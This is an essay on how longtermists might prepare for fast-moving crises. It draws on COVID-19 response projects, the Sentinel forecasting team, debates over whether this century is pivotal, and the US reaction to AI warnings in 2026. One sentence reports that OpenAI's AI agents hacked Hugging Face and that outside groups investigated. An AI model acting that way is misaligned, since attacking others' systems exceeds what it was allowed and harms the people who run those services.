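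Anthropic's record supports both sides. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes an exchange between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin listed things that speed up the race, including deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and the company's decision to drop its promise to stop if it couldn't show that its AI was safe. Amodei listed sacrifices the company had made in the other direction, such as delaying a model and supporting a California safety law. Neither list shows what other companies would have done if Anthropic had never existed, which we would need to know to judge the people who helped build it.

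Employees also have some power that outsiders lack. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that public pressure on these companies has achieved a lot for little effort, partly because the companies fear losing staff. A petition asking the US government to pace AI development gained 1,386 signatures, 394 of them from OpenAI employees. Jasmine Wang, who signed it, guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at the leading companies, in a post reproduced in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

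OpenAI later fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It said they had mishandled sensitive information and that it hadn't fired anyone for raising safety concerns. Korbak and colleagues wrote that they had followed the company's norms at the time, and that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, the firings show that an employee can lose their influence over safety within a day.

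How much a researcher adds by staying in a job depends on who would replace them. If the replacement would do 80% as well, staying adds only a fifth of what the job produces. An outside group that can't find anyone else would gain much more if the researcher joined it. Carlsmith joined Anthropic in 2025 to help decide what character and values its AI should have, which few outsiders could influence directly. Bengio's advice is much more convincing for people whose work another safety researcher could easily continue.

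It would work badly if everyone followed it. When OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research investigated from outside, and Korbak was METR's technical contact inside OpenAI. The investigators needed to be independent of the company, but they also needed someone inside who understood the systems and wanted them to find out what had happened.

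## What rapid-response efforts have achieved

Most evidence about rapid response comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, and most accounts come from the people who ran the responses. They could usually tell whether anyone was using their work, but it is much harder to establish whether it saved lives, and few tried to measure that.

### Epidemic Forecasting

Kulveit started Epidemic Forecasting in early 2020 with colleagues from FHI and friends from the Czech effective altruism community. Its first product was a website that estimated how many people were infected in most countries and showed how the epidemic might develop with no restrictions, a mild response or a strong one. Kulveit says the site had the best such estimates in the world at one point, though he does not compare them with other groups' estimates. He also says they often differed from the number of confirmed cases by a factor of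 10 to 100, a gap that would have mattered to anyone deciding how many hospital beds to prepare.

The site may have suited its intended users less well than the group hoped. Epidemic Forecasting particularly wanted to help poorer countries, and it deliberately showed how uncertain its forecasts were. Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, surveyed 143 people from 46 countries who had taken part in discussions of COVID-19 policy. In high-income countries, 72% of respondents valued seeing uncertainty presented explicitly, compared with 34% in lower-middle-income countries and 23% in low-income ones. Almost half of those in the two poorer groups said their colleagues didn't understand how the models worked. The sample wasn't random, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that the group's direct work with officials in Pakistan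 and with the Africa CDC was more useful than the website alone, because officials could ask questions.

#### Which restrictions worked

Governments also needed to know which restrictions worked, and the group began studying this in mid-March 2020. Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, compared 41 countries, 34 of them European, between 22 January and 30 May. Because governments had introduced different measures on different dates, the study could estimate each measure's effect separately. Its model used daily cases and deaths to estimate new infections, and used those to estimate R, the average number of people each infected person infects. It then related changes in R to the measures in force.

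| Measure | Reduction in R | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people | 23% | 0 to 40% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 people | 34% | 12 to 52% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% | 17 to 60% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed, such as bars | 18% | −8 to 40% |
| Most non-essential businesses closed | 27% | −3 to 49% |
| Schools and universities both closed | 38% | 16 to 54% |
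| Stay-at-home order, on top of everything else | 13% | −5 to 31% |

The reductions combine roughly by multiplication. Without any measures, R averaged 3.3. If a country closed its schools, universities and high-risk businesses and limited gatherings to 10 people, the middle estimates give:

3.3 × (1 − 0.38) × (1 − 0.18) × (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.97

An epidemic shrinks when R is below 1, so some countries could perhaps have controlled the first wave without ordering people to stay at home. But an R of 0.97 is only just below 1 and the ranges are wide, so no country could have counted on this.

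Brauner and colleagues repeated the analysis in 206 ways, for example by leaving out a country or changing how long infections take to show up in the data. A stay-at-home order added less than 17.5% in 96% of these versions. But the study couldn't separate the effect of closing schools from that of closing universities, or tell how much of the effect came from people becoming more careful once they saw schools close. Banholzer, Feuerriegel and Vach (2022), in *Estimating and explaining cross-country variation in the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, later found that such measures worked much better in countries like Switzerland and New Zealand than in countries like Singapore and France. A minister in one country could therefore probably rely more on the ranking of the measures than on the percentages.

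*Science* published the paper in December 2020, about nine months after the work began. That is quick for a leading journal, but Europe's second wave had already arrived. Kulveit says civil servants in several governments used the results, though he doesn't say which decisions the paper changed. He also says it became one of the ten most discussed papers in the journal's history.

The group had released an earlier draft that covered costs as well as benefits. A government needs to know both to choose between restrictions. To estimate the costs, the group had surveyed people on how much they would mind each measure, for instance by asking them to compare two weeks of closed bars with two months of compulsory masks. Reviewers objected to the survey, and the group eventually removed the cost estimates. Kulveit thought a version that kept them would have appeared in a much worse journal and had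 much less influence. Reviewers also disliked one of the group's main innovations, the use of skilled forecasters to estimate unknown quantities.

#### Advice to the Czech government and to vaccine makers

Kulveit also advised the Czech government, mostly outside his work with Epidemic Forecasting. In March 2020 he helped design the country's new contact-tracing system. He later sat on a small committee that designed PES, which adjusted restrictions automatically as measures of risk rose or fell. From March to June 2021 he helped run a Czech equivalent of SAGE, Britain's scientific advisory group for emergencies. Most Czech journalists who covered the pandemic followed his Facebook posts, and about 5% of the population read one of his articles.

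Kulveit had unusually close access to Czech ministers for someone who had been working on AI alignment a year earlier. It is hard to say what the advice achieved, because confidentiality prevents Kulveit from describing which parts ministers took. By the time the advisory group started, Czechia already had one of the highest COVID-19 death rates in the world.

In late spring 2020 the group also found a way to help vaccine companies. A vaccine trial can't finish until enough participants have caught the disease, so companies want to run it where infections will be high. They have to choose the sites weeks or months ahead, so a good forecast could save months. Epidemic Forecasting joined a team of modellers advising one large manufacturer, but COVID-19 was common in so many places that the choice of site mattered little. Kulveit still considers the work an excellent bet, and probably the best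 attempt by effective altruists to speed up vaccines.

He estimates that all this work made up between a "large portion" and a majority of effective altruists' impact on the pandemic in its first 18 months. He is judging his own work, and the estimate compares it only with what other effective altruists did.

The group was short of money as well as managers. A single donor, Tim Telleen-Lawton, had funded its start. In mid-2020, Oxford's rules and those of an outside funder blocked a grant, and no effective altruist funder provided the money instead. Kulveit thinks $100,000 to $500,000 that June would have made the project significantly more useful.

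### What became of ALERT and Sentinel

Kulveit and Leech proposed ALERT, their reserve team, partly to solve these problems in advance, but it never became a lasting organisation. Sempere writes in *History and origins of the Sentinel project* that the proposal "failed to coalesce" after several attempts. When he sought funding on Manifund to try again, he wrote that the idea had plenty of theory but lacked execution, and that everyone who had partly taken it on had given up.

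Leech replied there that he had checked that both volunteers and organisations wanted such a team. Large funders were harder to win over. Joel Becker, one of the first donors to Sempere's version, recalled that Open Philanthropy had hesitated because it set a very high bar for whoever would run the team, though he warned that his memory might be inaccurate. If he was right, concerns about who would lead ALERT held it back at least as much as doubts about the idea.

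ALERT's organisers had a list of people interested in becoming reservists. They asked everyone on it to fill in a new form rather than giving Sempere the list, and he says a large majority never filled it in. The low response is a concern because ALERT's design relied on people who would drop their work almost immediately, though people might respond more readily to a catastrophe than to a request to join someone else's smaller project.

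Sempere's project, soon renamed Sentinel, began with $10,000 in March 2024. Forecasting went well from the start. He recruited the forecasters, led them for a few weeks and then let them take turns leading. By late 2024 their software was sorting through about two million news items a week. In April 2026 they were still publishing a weekly brief.

The accuracy of the forecasts is harder to judge. Sur and Sempere report a Brier score of 0.178, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Perfect forecasts score 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. But a forecaster can get a good score by choosing easy questions, and Sur and Sempere say they don't know what to compare their score with.

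The emergency response team did much less. Sentinel partly convened it when Iran attacked Israel in April 2024. The forecasters had warned of the attack a week ahead and again the day before, so conditions were about as favourable as the team could expect. The members took no action, but they learned how to assemble faster next time.

In November 2024 Sentinel planned to recruit 20 reservists and publish reports on three real interventions within a year, on a budget of about $346,000. A year later Sur and Sempere said they had put less emphasis on emergency response because money was short. By July 2026 Sentinel described its response team as "somewhat inactive" and was still looking for someone to lead it.

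### From warning to action

Sempere wrote on Manifund in 2024 that he felt much better about Sentinel's ability to detect a Chinese invasion of Taiwan two weeks early than about its ability to do anything about it.

He had been in that position before, in early 2022, when he and Misha Yagudin saw Russia's invasion of Ukraine coming about two weeks ahead. They made about $19,000 on prediction markets, but were disappointed that they couldn't help enough people leave Ukraine or Russia, or affect the outcome. Kulveit had made ten times his money in two weeks by betting against the stock market before most people took COVID-19 seriously. Anyone who turns out to be right can make money in a market, but a minister has to know the forecaster, believe the forecast and be able to do something about it.

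Sentinel's forecasts don't usually come with recommendations. In its brief of 20 April 2026 (Sempere, 2026, *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*), the forecasters gave a 14% chance that a cyberattack or series of attacks would cause more than $15 billion of damage within a year. A bank might respond by testing its backups and a government by putting more engineers on call, but somebody would have to bring each of them a specific request. When Becker gave money to the project, he worried that the team would raise an alarm and nobody would respond.

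Some early sceptics told Sentinel to focus on forecasting and leave the response to others. Sentinel answered that a response team attached to the forecasters could act sooner, but admitted that this was unproven. It remains unproven, and Sentinel now mostly forecasts and leaves the response to others, as the sceptics advised.

#### Agreeing on the response beforehand

Humanitarian agencies have faced the same problem for decades. *The Long Road to Acting Ahead* (Jaime, Tozier de la Poterie et al., 2026) traces how disaster warnings repeatedly failed to produce timely action because of poor communication and too little local capacity, money and political will. Agencies responded with a method called anticipatory action. Before the season starts, they agree on a forecast threshold, what they will do if a forecast crosses it, and who will pay, so that nobody has to write a funding proposal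 when the forecast comes.

Jaime and colleagues review evidence that acting when a warning threshold is crossed can protect people's food supplies and belongings and improve coordination, though it works less well in conflict zones and places with little data. Applying this approach to existential risk would be harder. Floods and droughts happen often enough for an agency to learn which thresholds work, but nobody has such a record for AI accidents. A threshold chosen without one could easily be too high, or so low that it triggers constant false alarms.

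The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which began in 2017, shows how fixed conditions can delay or prevent payouts. Investors bought high-interest bonds and agreed to lose some of their money if a pandemic met conditions in the contract. These included a 12-week wait from the start of the outbreak and a minimum number of deaths in more than one country. The bonds paid nothing for an Ebola epidemic that killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2018, because too few people died outside the country. COVID-19 met the conditions on 31 March 2020, two months after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. About $196 million then went to 64 poor countries.

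Investors wanted conditions that nobody could dispute, which take time to confirm. Managers of Sur and Sempere's proposed emergency fund could spend the money quickly, but the fund's weakness would be its reliance on their judgement.

### VaccinateCA

A response is much easier when the people who need the information can act on it themselves. In January 2021, Californians were phoning dozens of clinics looking for a COVID-19 vaccine, while the state reported that it had used only 27% of the doses delivered to it. *The story of VaccinateCA* (Works in Progress, 2022), by the project's chief executive Patrick McKenzie, describes how about 70 volunteers began work the night after he suggested on Twitter that someone build a website. They phoned pharmacists, asked whether they had doses and for whom, and published the answers. By the end of the first day they had made about 125 calls and found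 24 places with vaccine.

A state official had told the team that a map could do harm by sending elderly people to places that turned them away. McKenzie thought this was a good argument against publishing a wrong map, but that the team didn't need to wait until the map was perfect. Five days later the same official was impressed and offered to help.

By late May the project was tracking more than 75,000 locations across the United States. Most people who saw its data saw it on Google or other large sites rather than on the project's own. It spent $1.2 million, about half on a staff of around ten and half on call centres. California paid more than $50 million in 2021 for My Turn, its official booking system, which also did things VaccinateCA didn't, such as making appointments.

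VaccinateCA had no authority over vaccine doses, but it didn't need any because a pharmacist could tell any caller what was in stock and anyone could publish the answer. The federal government could publish less because it had promised some pharmacy chains not to reveal their supplies. By McKenzie's account, the official national website showed only about half of the country's doses when President Biden announced it in May.

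The model also had limits. The team considered expanding abroad. Several funders suggested one country, but contacts there warned that the government would have local volunteers arrested and beaten if they embarrassed it. In June 2021, funders who thought the shortage was over redirected grants they had promised the team. The team had planned to continue until the end of August, but it dismissed its staff at the end of June and closed the service in early August.

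McKenzie wrote in 2022 that the project had helped save "many thousands of lives". Introducing a later podcast episode, *That time we accidentally created national healthcare infrastructure, with Dave Kasten*, he put the number at probably a few thousand. If it saved 3,000 lives, the project cost $400 per life, not counting the volunteers' time. He doesn't explain how he reached either figure, and many people who used the site would have found a dose a little later without it. But even if he overestimated a hundredfold, the cost would be $40,000 per life, which is still very good by the standards of American health spending.

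### Fast Grants

Fast Grants funded scientists already working on COVID-19. a16z's *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), by the programme's founders, says they launched it in April 2020, about ten days after having the idea. Scientists could apply in under half an hour. The first applicants got a decision within 48 hours, and later rounds took up to two weeks. The founders compare this with the 200 to 600 days that decisions usually take at the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research.

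The programme received 4,000 serious applications in its first week and more than 6,000 in all. In 2020 it raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants, averaging roughly $190,000 each. About 20 reviewers, mostly early in their careers, spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours each on the work. That comes to 4 to 8 minutes per application, although at least three people read each one that was funded. A project didn't need everyone's approval if one or two reviewers strongly favoured funding it.

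The founders could move this quickly partly because they used an existing programme at George Mason University, whose staff already knew how to make small grants fast. Several donors gave at least $1 million each without speaking to the founders. Epidemic Forecasting had neither advantage when it needed $100,000 a few months later.

In a survey of Fast Grants recipients, 64% said their work wouldn't have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. Scientists have good reason to give their funder favorable answers, and the founders think most recipients would probably have found the money eventually. The founders' best guess is that the grants made some quite important work happen about six months earlier. They are also clear that Fast Grants had no effect on when vaccines arrived, which mattered most.

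The grants helped a Yale team show that saliva tests could work as well as nasal swabs, at a time when swabs were scarce. They also helped increase the sequencing of virus samples in the United States about sixfold around the start of 2021, which made new variants easier to spot. The programme did much worse with drug trials. It paid for several trials of existing drugs in the United States, but very few took place, mostly because university ethics boards and other committees could take months to approve them, even when the money had arrived in two days.

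### An institute that changed its task

Existing organisations can also respond without setting up a new team. The Institute for Disease Modeling, near Seattle and connected to the Gates Foundation, already employed people who understood how infections spread. Famulare, one of its modellers, wrote a candid account of its COVID-19 work in October 2021 and published it four years later.

The institute talked to officials in many places during March and April 2020 and found two health departments that really wanted help. It already had ties with one, in Seattle's King County, through an influenza study. The other, Washington state's, noticed that work and got in touch. Its senior officials gave staff time to work with the modellers and arranged data-sharing agreements as they went along. Famulare also credits Governor Jay Inslee for asking precise questions that the modellers could answer.

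The institute already had staff in place, but Famulare still found its mobilisation "frustratingly slow". In March it had seven candidate models, which it reduced to four. The same few people did much of the most urgent analysis, and some burned out. By September 2020 the institute was sometimes stuck on less useful projects because it had made commitments to partners who relied on them.

The institute also had a reputation to protect. Famulare regrets that it didn't publicly press for better masks for farm and warehouse workers in summer 2020, even though its modellers thought the need was clear. VaccinateCA's volunteers had far less to lose by annoying officials. But Washington's officials might have trusted the institute less if it had campaigned against them in public.

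Famulare contrasts this work with a group of outside modellers organised by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The group had a head start because it grew out of an existing influenza forecasting project. But its main supporter at the CDC was too junior to influence decisions, and the group took three months to agree on a set of planning scenarios while new data arrived every day. Famulare's institute had mostly chosen to stay out of the group, so he isn't a neutral judge. If he is right, a standing arrangement between modellers and a government can be worse than none, because it can use up the modellers' time without their work reaching anyone who makes decisions.

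### Which conditions mattered

| Effort | Ties before the crisis | Clear user | Money at the start | Authority it needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic Forecasting | Among its members | Governments that asked for help | One donor | University approval to accept grants |
| VaccinateCA | Friends in the technology industry | People looking for a vaccine | Very little | None to publish |
| Fast Grants | An existing grant programme | Scientists already studying COVID-19 | Large gifts within weeks | None to pay, but trials needed approval |
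| Institute for Disease Modeling | One county health department | State and county officials | An existing budget | Agreements to share data |
| Sentinel's response team | Some members knew each other | None fixed in advance | No separate budget | Would depend on the emergency |

Having a clear user seems to have mattered most. Each of the first four efforts found people who already wanted what it could provide. Sentinel assembled its team in April 2024 without knowing who needed its help or for what, and this was hard to work out during a missile attack.

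None of these teams had much formal authority, and the fastest two chose tasks that required almost none. Petr Ludwig, a Czech writer, also needed almost no authority for his spring 2020 campaign, which showed people how to make their own masks. Nearly all of Czechia was wearing masks within about a week, and Kulveit and Leech think the campaign probably brought mask-wearing in Western countries forward by weeks. They contrast him with American rationalists, who were right about masks early and had fairly close contacts in public health, but barely influenced US policy.

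Money mattered more for continuing these efforts than for starting them. VaccinateCA began with little more than McKenzie's offer to pay for its servers, but it closed early when funders left. Epidemic Forecasting started on one person's donation but then couldn't build its most ambitious model. A fund that can pay within days would therefore probably do the most good a few months into a crisis, once a team has shown that people use its work.

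Prior relationships helped teams advise governments but were less important for helping the public directly. Christen and colleagues' 13 interviews with people involved in COVID-19 policy suggest that officials' trust in forecasts depended on personal and institutional ties as well as on the statistics. But access to officials helps only if the advice is good. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation had at least $400 million in commitments from the Gates Foundation, and its forecasts were among the most influential of the first wave. Kulveit and Leech, who as rival forecasters aren't impartial, think those forecasts were poor and probably misled governments badly. Any team that ministers listen to could do similar harm if its advice is wrong.

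These comparisons rest on a few cases, and people who ran successful projects are more likely to write long accounts of them. The pandemic also lasted long enough for teams to correct early mistakes. Kulveit joined the Czech advisory group a year into it, and Washington's modellers and officials spent months working out how to help each other. In a two-week emergency, a team would have only the contacts, money and permissions it started with.

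## Whether influence is concentrated in short periods

How much longtermists should spend on readiness for emergencies depends on how much of the future those emergencies determine. Philosophers have mostly debated the broader question of whether this century matters more than others. Kulveit and Leech's case for a standing team depends on the answers to both.

### Whether this century is unusually influential

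The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought new technology would soon let people transform themselves and their successors, and that if humanity survived the next few centuries, its descendants could spread through the galaxy.

Parfit never argued for this claim in print. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, describes two views that would support it. On the "time of perils" view, from the astronomer Carl Sagan, the risk of extinction is unusually high now but will fall if humanity survives the next few centuries. On the "value lock-in" view, a coming technology, most likely smarter-than-human AI, will let whoever controls it impose their values on the rest of history.

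MacAskill defines how influential a time is as the expected good that someone could do then by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. Under this definition, ignorance makes a time less influential. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed all of later history, with no way of knowing it, lived at a "pivotal" time but not an influential one.

MacAskill then asks whether people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, in a civilisation that goes on to settle other stars. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it is still one in 100 million. Raising that chance to one in ten would require evidence about 10 million times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. A randomised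 trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance gives a factor of about three, and he doubts that informal arguments about future technology deserve much more.

He thinks a mistake in our reasoning is a more likely explanation. Someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it. People also tend to overrate the importance of their own times. More than 2,000 years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his ruler to unify the country, saying this was the one moment in 10,000 ages.

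MacAskill's second argument is that influence has been rising. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, accepted slavery as natural and knew of almost no existential risks. We would rather they had left their money to us than spent it on what seemed best at the time. Even in 1970, nobody had described nuclear winter. If knowledge keeps growing, later people should be able to use resources better than we can.

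MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual in some ways. Fast growth can't last, because after 10,000 years of 2% annual growth, the economy would be equivalent to 10¹⁹ of today's economies for every atom in the galaxy. People are also more likely to invent a decisive technology while technology is advancing quickly. But he thinks this only shows that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. Rapid change also makes long-term projects much harder to plan, which takes away one of longtermists' advantages.

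#### Replies to MacAskill

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that MacAskill has changed Parfit's claim. Parfit's hinge is a time when humanity might die out, so someone who thinks we live in such a time can't assume that trillions of people will follow. If we knew they would, reducing the risk of extinction now wouldn't be urgent.

A fair starting probability has to account for short futures as well as long ones. Mogensen puts today's population at 7.7 billion. If there is a 10% chance that these people are the last, the chance of being among the million most influential people alive now or in the future is at least 10% of one in 7,700, or one in 77,000. That is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure for a very large future. Raising it to one in ten would still take strong evidence, with a Bayes factor of about 8,600.

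Ord has proposed a different starting assumption, under which earlier people are more likely to be the most influential. MacAskill replies that Ord's method would have predicted that the most influential people lived in the past.

Mogensen also finds it odd to call people in 1600 less influential than us, since they could affect everything that happened afterwards, including what we can do. MacAskill gets this result by leaving investment out of his definition of influence, and he counts recruiting altruists as investment. Yet he seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending, and Mogensen can't find a principle that separates this from recruiting altruists.

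Mogensen's correction removes the astronomically small starting probability, but it doesn't show that the 2020s matter more than the 2120s. MacAskill's description of the evidence is out of date. Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive now rely heavily on measured trends, but the claims that it might take over and that a small group could prevent this still rest mostly on argument.

A donor deciding whether to spend or invest only needs to compare the present with dates when the money could still be spent. At a 5% return after inflation, money grows about 1.6-fold in ten years and 17,000-fold in 200. Leaving aside diminishing returns and the risk of losing the fund, spending now beats saving until 2036 if a dollar does more than 1.6 times as much good today as it would then, but the threshold for 2226 is 17,000 times. Someone who expects AI to settle most of the future within ten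 or 20 years can largely ignore the comparison with 2226.

### Why high risk alone isn't a reason to act now

People often argue for reducing existential risk now on the grounds that the risk is very high. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, finds that high risk can weaken the case. His simplest model, which comes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, gives every century the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r:

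expected value of the future = v × (1 − r) / r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like ours, because humanity probably won't last long. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999 such centuries.

If v is the value of a century and r is the risk per century, surviving this century is worth v / r. At a risk of 20%, that is 5v, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, adds two percentage points of survival, worth 0.1v. At a risk of 2%, cutting it by a tenth adds only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth 50v, so the cut is again worth 0.1v. Cutting the risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century's value, whatever the risk. A cut of a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high.

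The result changes if the danger is temporary. Thorstad's "time of perils" model has a number of centuries with a 20% risk each, followed by a much lower risk in every later century. The table shows what it is worth to cut this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like ours:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
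| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Someone who thinks the risk is 20% per century therefore needs to believe that it will soon fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Thorstad doubts that it will. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but he finds few details about how that would happen or why it would reduce risk so much. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend enough on safety to bring risk down, but the danger comes from consumption, while most people who expect high risk worry about new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes at about one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole.

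Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period, for example if one system manages the other risks. That leaves a large gap in his argument, because many longtermists who fear AI also expect it to bring lasting stability if it goes well. For them, the dangerous period could last decades, and the bottom left of the table applies. They still have to explain why the risk would stay so low for thousands of years.

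Even if the dangerous period is short, the present century matters no more in the model than the other perilous ones. Humanity has to survive all of them, so cutting the risk by a tenth in any one raises the chance of reaching safety by the same amount. A donor who expects two such centuries could invest for the second and have about 130 times as much money after 100 years at 5%. High risk favours spending now only if the danger will soon be over, or if today's work does much more per dollar than later work. If the risk never falls, saving for the distant future and reducing this century's risk are both worth much less than longtermists usually suppose, which strengthens the case for helping people alive today.

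### From centuries to weeks

Kulveit and Leech infer that if this century is a hinge, some of its months will matter far more than others. It would be surprising if influence were spread evenly. But the important months might not look like crises, and they might go unrecognised at the time. A century has about 5,200 weeks, so believing that this week is the decisive one requires good evidence, though far less than MacAskill demands for the claim that we live at the most influential time in history.

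The difference between pivotal and influential times also matters for emergency teams. If six people decide in secret whether to start a war, that week is pivotal, but nobody outside the room can influence it. An emergency team needs weeks when its help could change a decision. Political scientists have studied such periods under three names.

#### Policy windows

In the 1970s, John Kingdon conducted 247 interviews, mostly with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, to find out why governments take up some issues and ignore others. He described three "streams" that flow largely independently: problems that get attention, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe a policy window as an often brief chance to bring the three together.

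Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that specialists may have to produce a solution before a problem gets attention, because attention often moves to another problem before anyone has time to design one from scratch. Many policy windows open, but most close before anyone uses them.

#### Focusing events

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events", sudden disasters that can open a policy window. When the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, the damage was easy to see and the public was outraged. Congress had failed for 14 years to agree on a law about cleaning up oil spills, but it passed one in August 1990. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, partly because its effects were much harder to see.

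The groups already organised before a disaster also affect the debate that follows. According to Mowl's summary of Birkland's book, earthquakes mainly lead to debate about preventing damage, while hurricanes mainly lead to debate about relief. Birkland attributes this to the broader and more cohesive coalition working on earthquakes. This supports the case for field-building, since such a coalition takes years to form.

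Opponents can also use a focusing event to their advantage. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, finds that most such events change which issues dominate debate in their field, but that groups often compete afterwards to expand or contain the issue. A team that has prepared only its own proposal may not be ready for that competition.

#### Critical junctures

A critical juncture is a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to have lasting effects. The political scientists Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen, who define it roughly this way, stress that "short" means short compared with how long the effects last. In a study of eight Latin American countries, Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier traced later political differences to the way each state first brought organised labour into politics. That process took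 between about nine and 23 years, depending on the country.

This is better evidence for influential decades than for influential weeks. It also relies on hindsight, because scholars usually identify a critical juncture by its consequences. Capoccia and Kelemen add that a juncture can end without change, and historians are more likely to overlook those cases.

### Three crises compared

The following three crises each had a phase in which events moved within days or weeks. They differ in what came of it:

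| | Cuban missile crisis | COVID-19 | AI warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 October 1962 | January 2020 | 8 September 2026 |
| Earlier work that led to a result | Partial test ban, August 1963 | mRNA vaccines, from December 2020 | California's law on AI auditors, 9 September 2026 |
| Improvised measures | Terms for removing missiles, within 13 days | Border closures and stay-at-home orders, within weeks | Voluntary White House accord, 29 September 2026 |
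| Late or missing | A ban on all nuclear tests | An international pandemic agreement, adopted only in May 2025 | A federal safety law, still missing on 4 December 2026 |

#### Cuba

The outcome of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days in October 1962, depended on a few people in Washington and Moscow. After the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. An outside team would have had almost no chance to help, however quickly it met.

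Earlier work was more useful in the following months. During the crisis, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. In June 1963 the governments agreed to set up a hotline, which people had proposed before the crisis. In August they signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Diplomats had begun negotiating a test ban in 1958, so they already knew that inspections were the main obstacle to a complete one. That obstacle remained, but the crisis probably made both leaders more willing to accept a partial ban they could agree on.

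#### COVID-19

Kulveit and Leech list measures that suddenly became possible in 2020, including total border closures, long stay-at-home orders, compulsory masks and unconditional payments to much of the population. Western governments largely improvised these policies, and some acted too late for the policies to have their full effect.

The vaccines depended much more on earlier research. Scientists had worked on mRNA for decades and had already studied related coronaviruses, so Moderna could give a volunteer the first dose of its vaccine on 16 March 2020, about nine weeks after researchers published the virus's genome. Fast Grants paid scientists within days but didn't speed up the vaccines.

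Kulveit and Leech say many other opportunities went unused. The World Health Organization's members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, after most people's attention had moved elsewhere.

#### The AI warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. By 11 September, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026).

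They had proposals to choose from. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that in July six House members from both parties had proposed compulsory security audits, and that Senate leaders were already working on their own bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that, as of 10 September, senators might introduce a bill the following week. One idea they discussed was a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask AI developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

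The timing and the politics were much less favourable. The House had only four working days left before the November election, and its Republican leaders gave no sign of treating the matter as urgent. On 29 September, the two senators leading the negotiations said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

That same day, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists its four commitments: internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to make sure problems are fixed. The accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors. It took only three weeks from Coxon's post to the signing, partly because the accord required so little.

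California's law is the first state law to set rules for how independent auditors evaluate AI products. The governor signed it the day after Coxon's post. Legislators had already passed it, so the post could not have influenced the text, though the surge of attention may have made it easier for OpenAI to support the law publicly.

In Kingdon's terms, Washington had a problem and several policies, but not favourable politics. The politics changed on 3 November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report majorities of at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Neither majority is close to the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a law will need either Trump's consent or many Republican votes.

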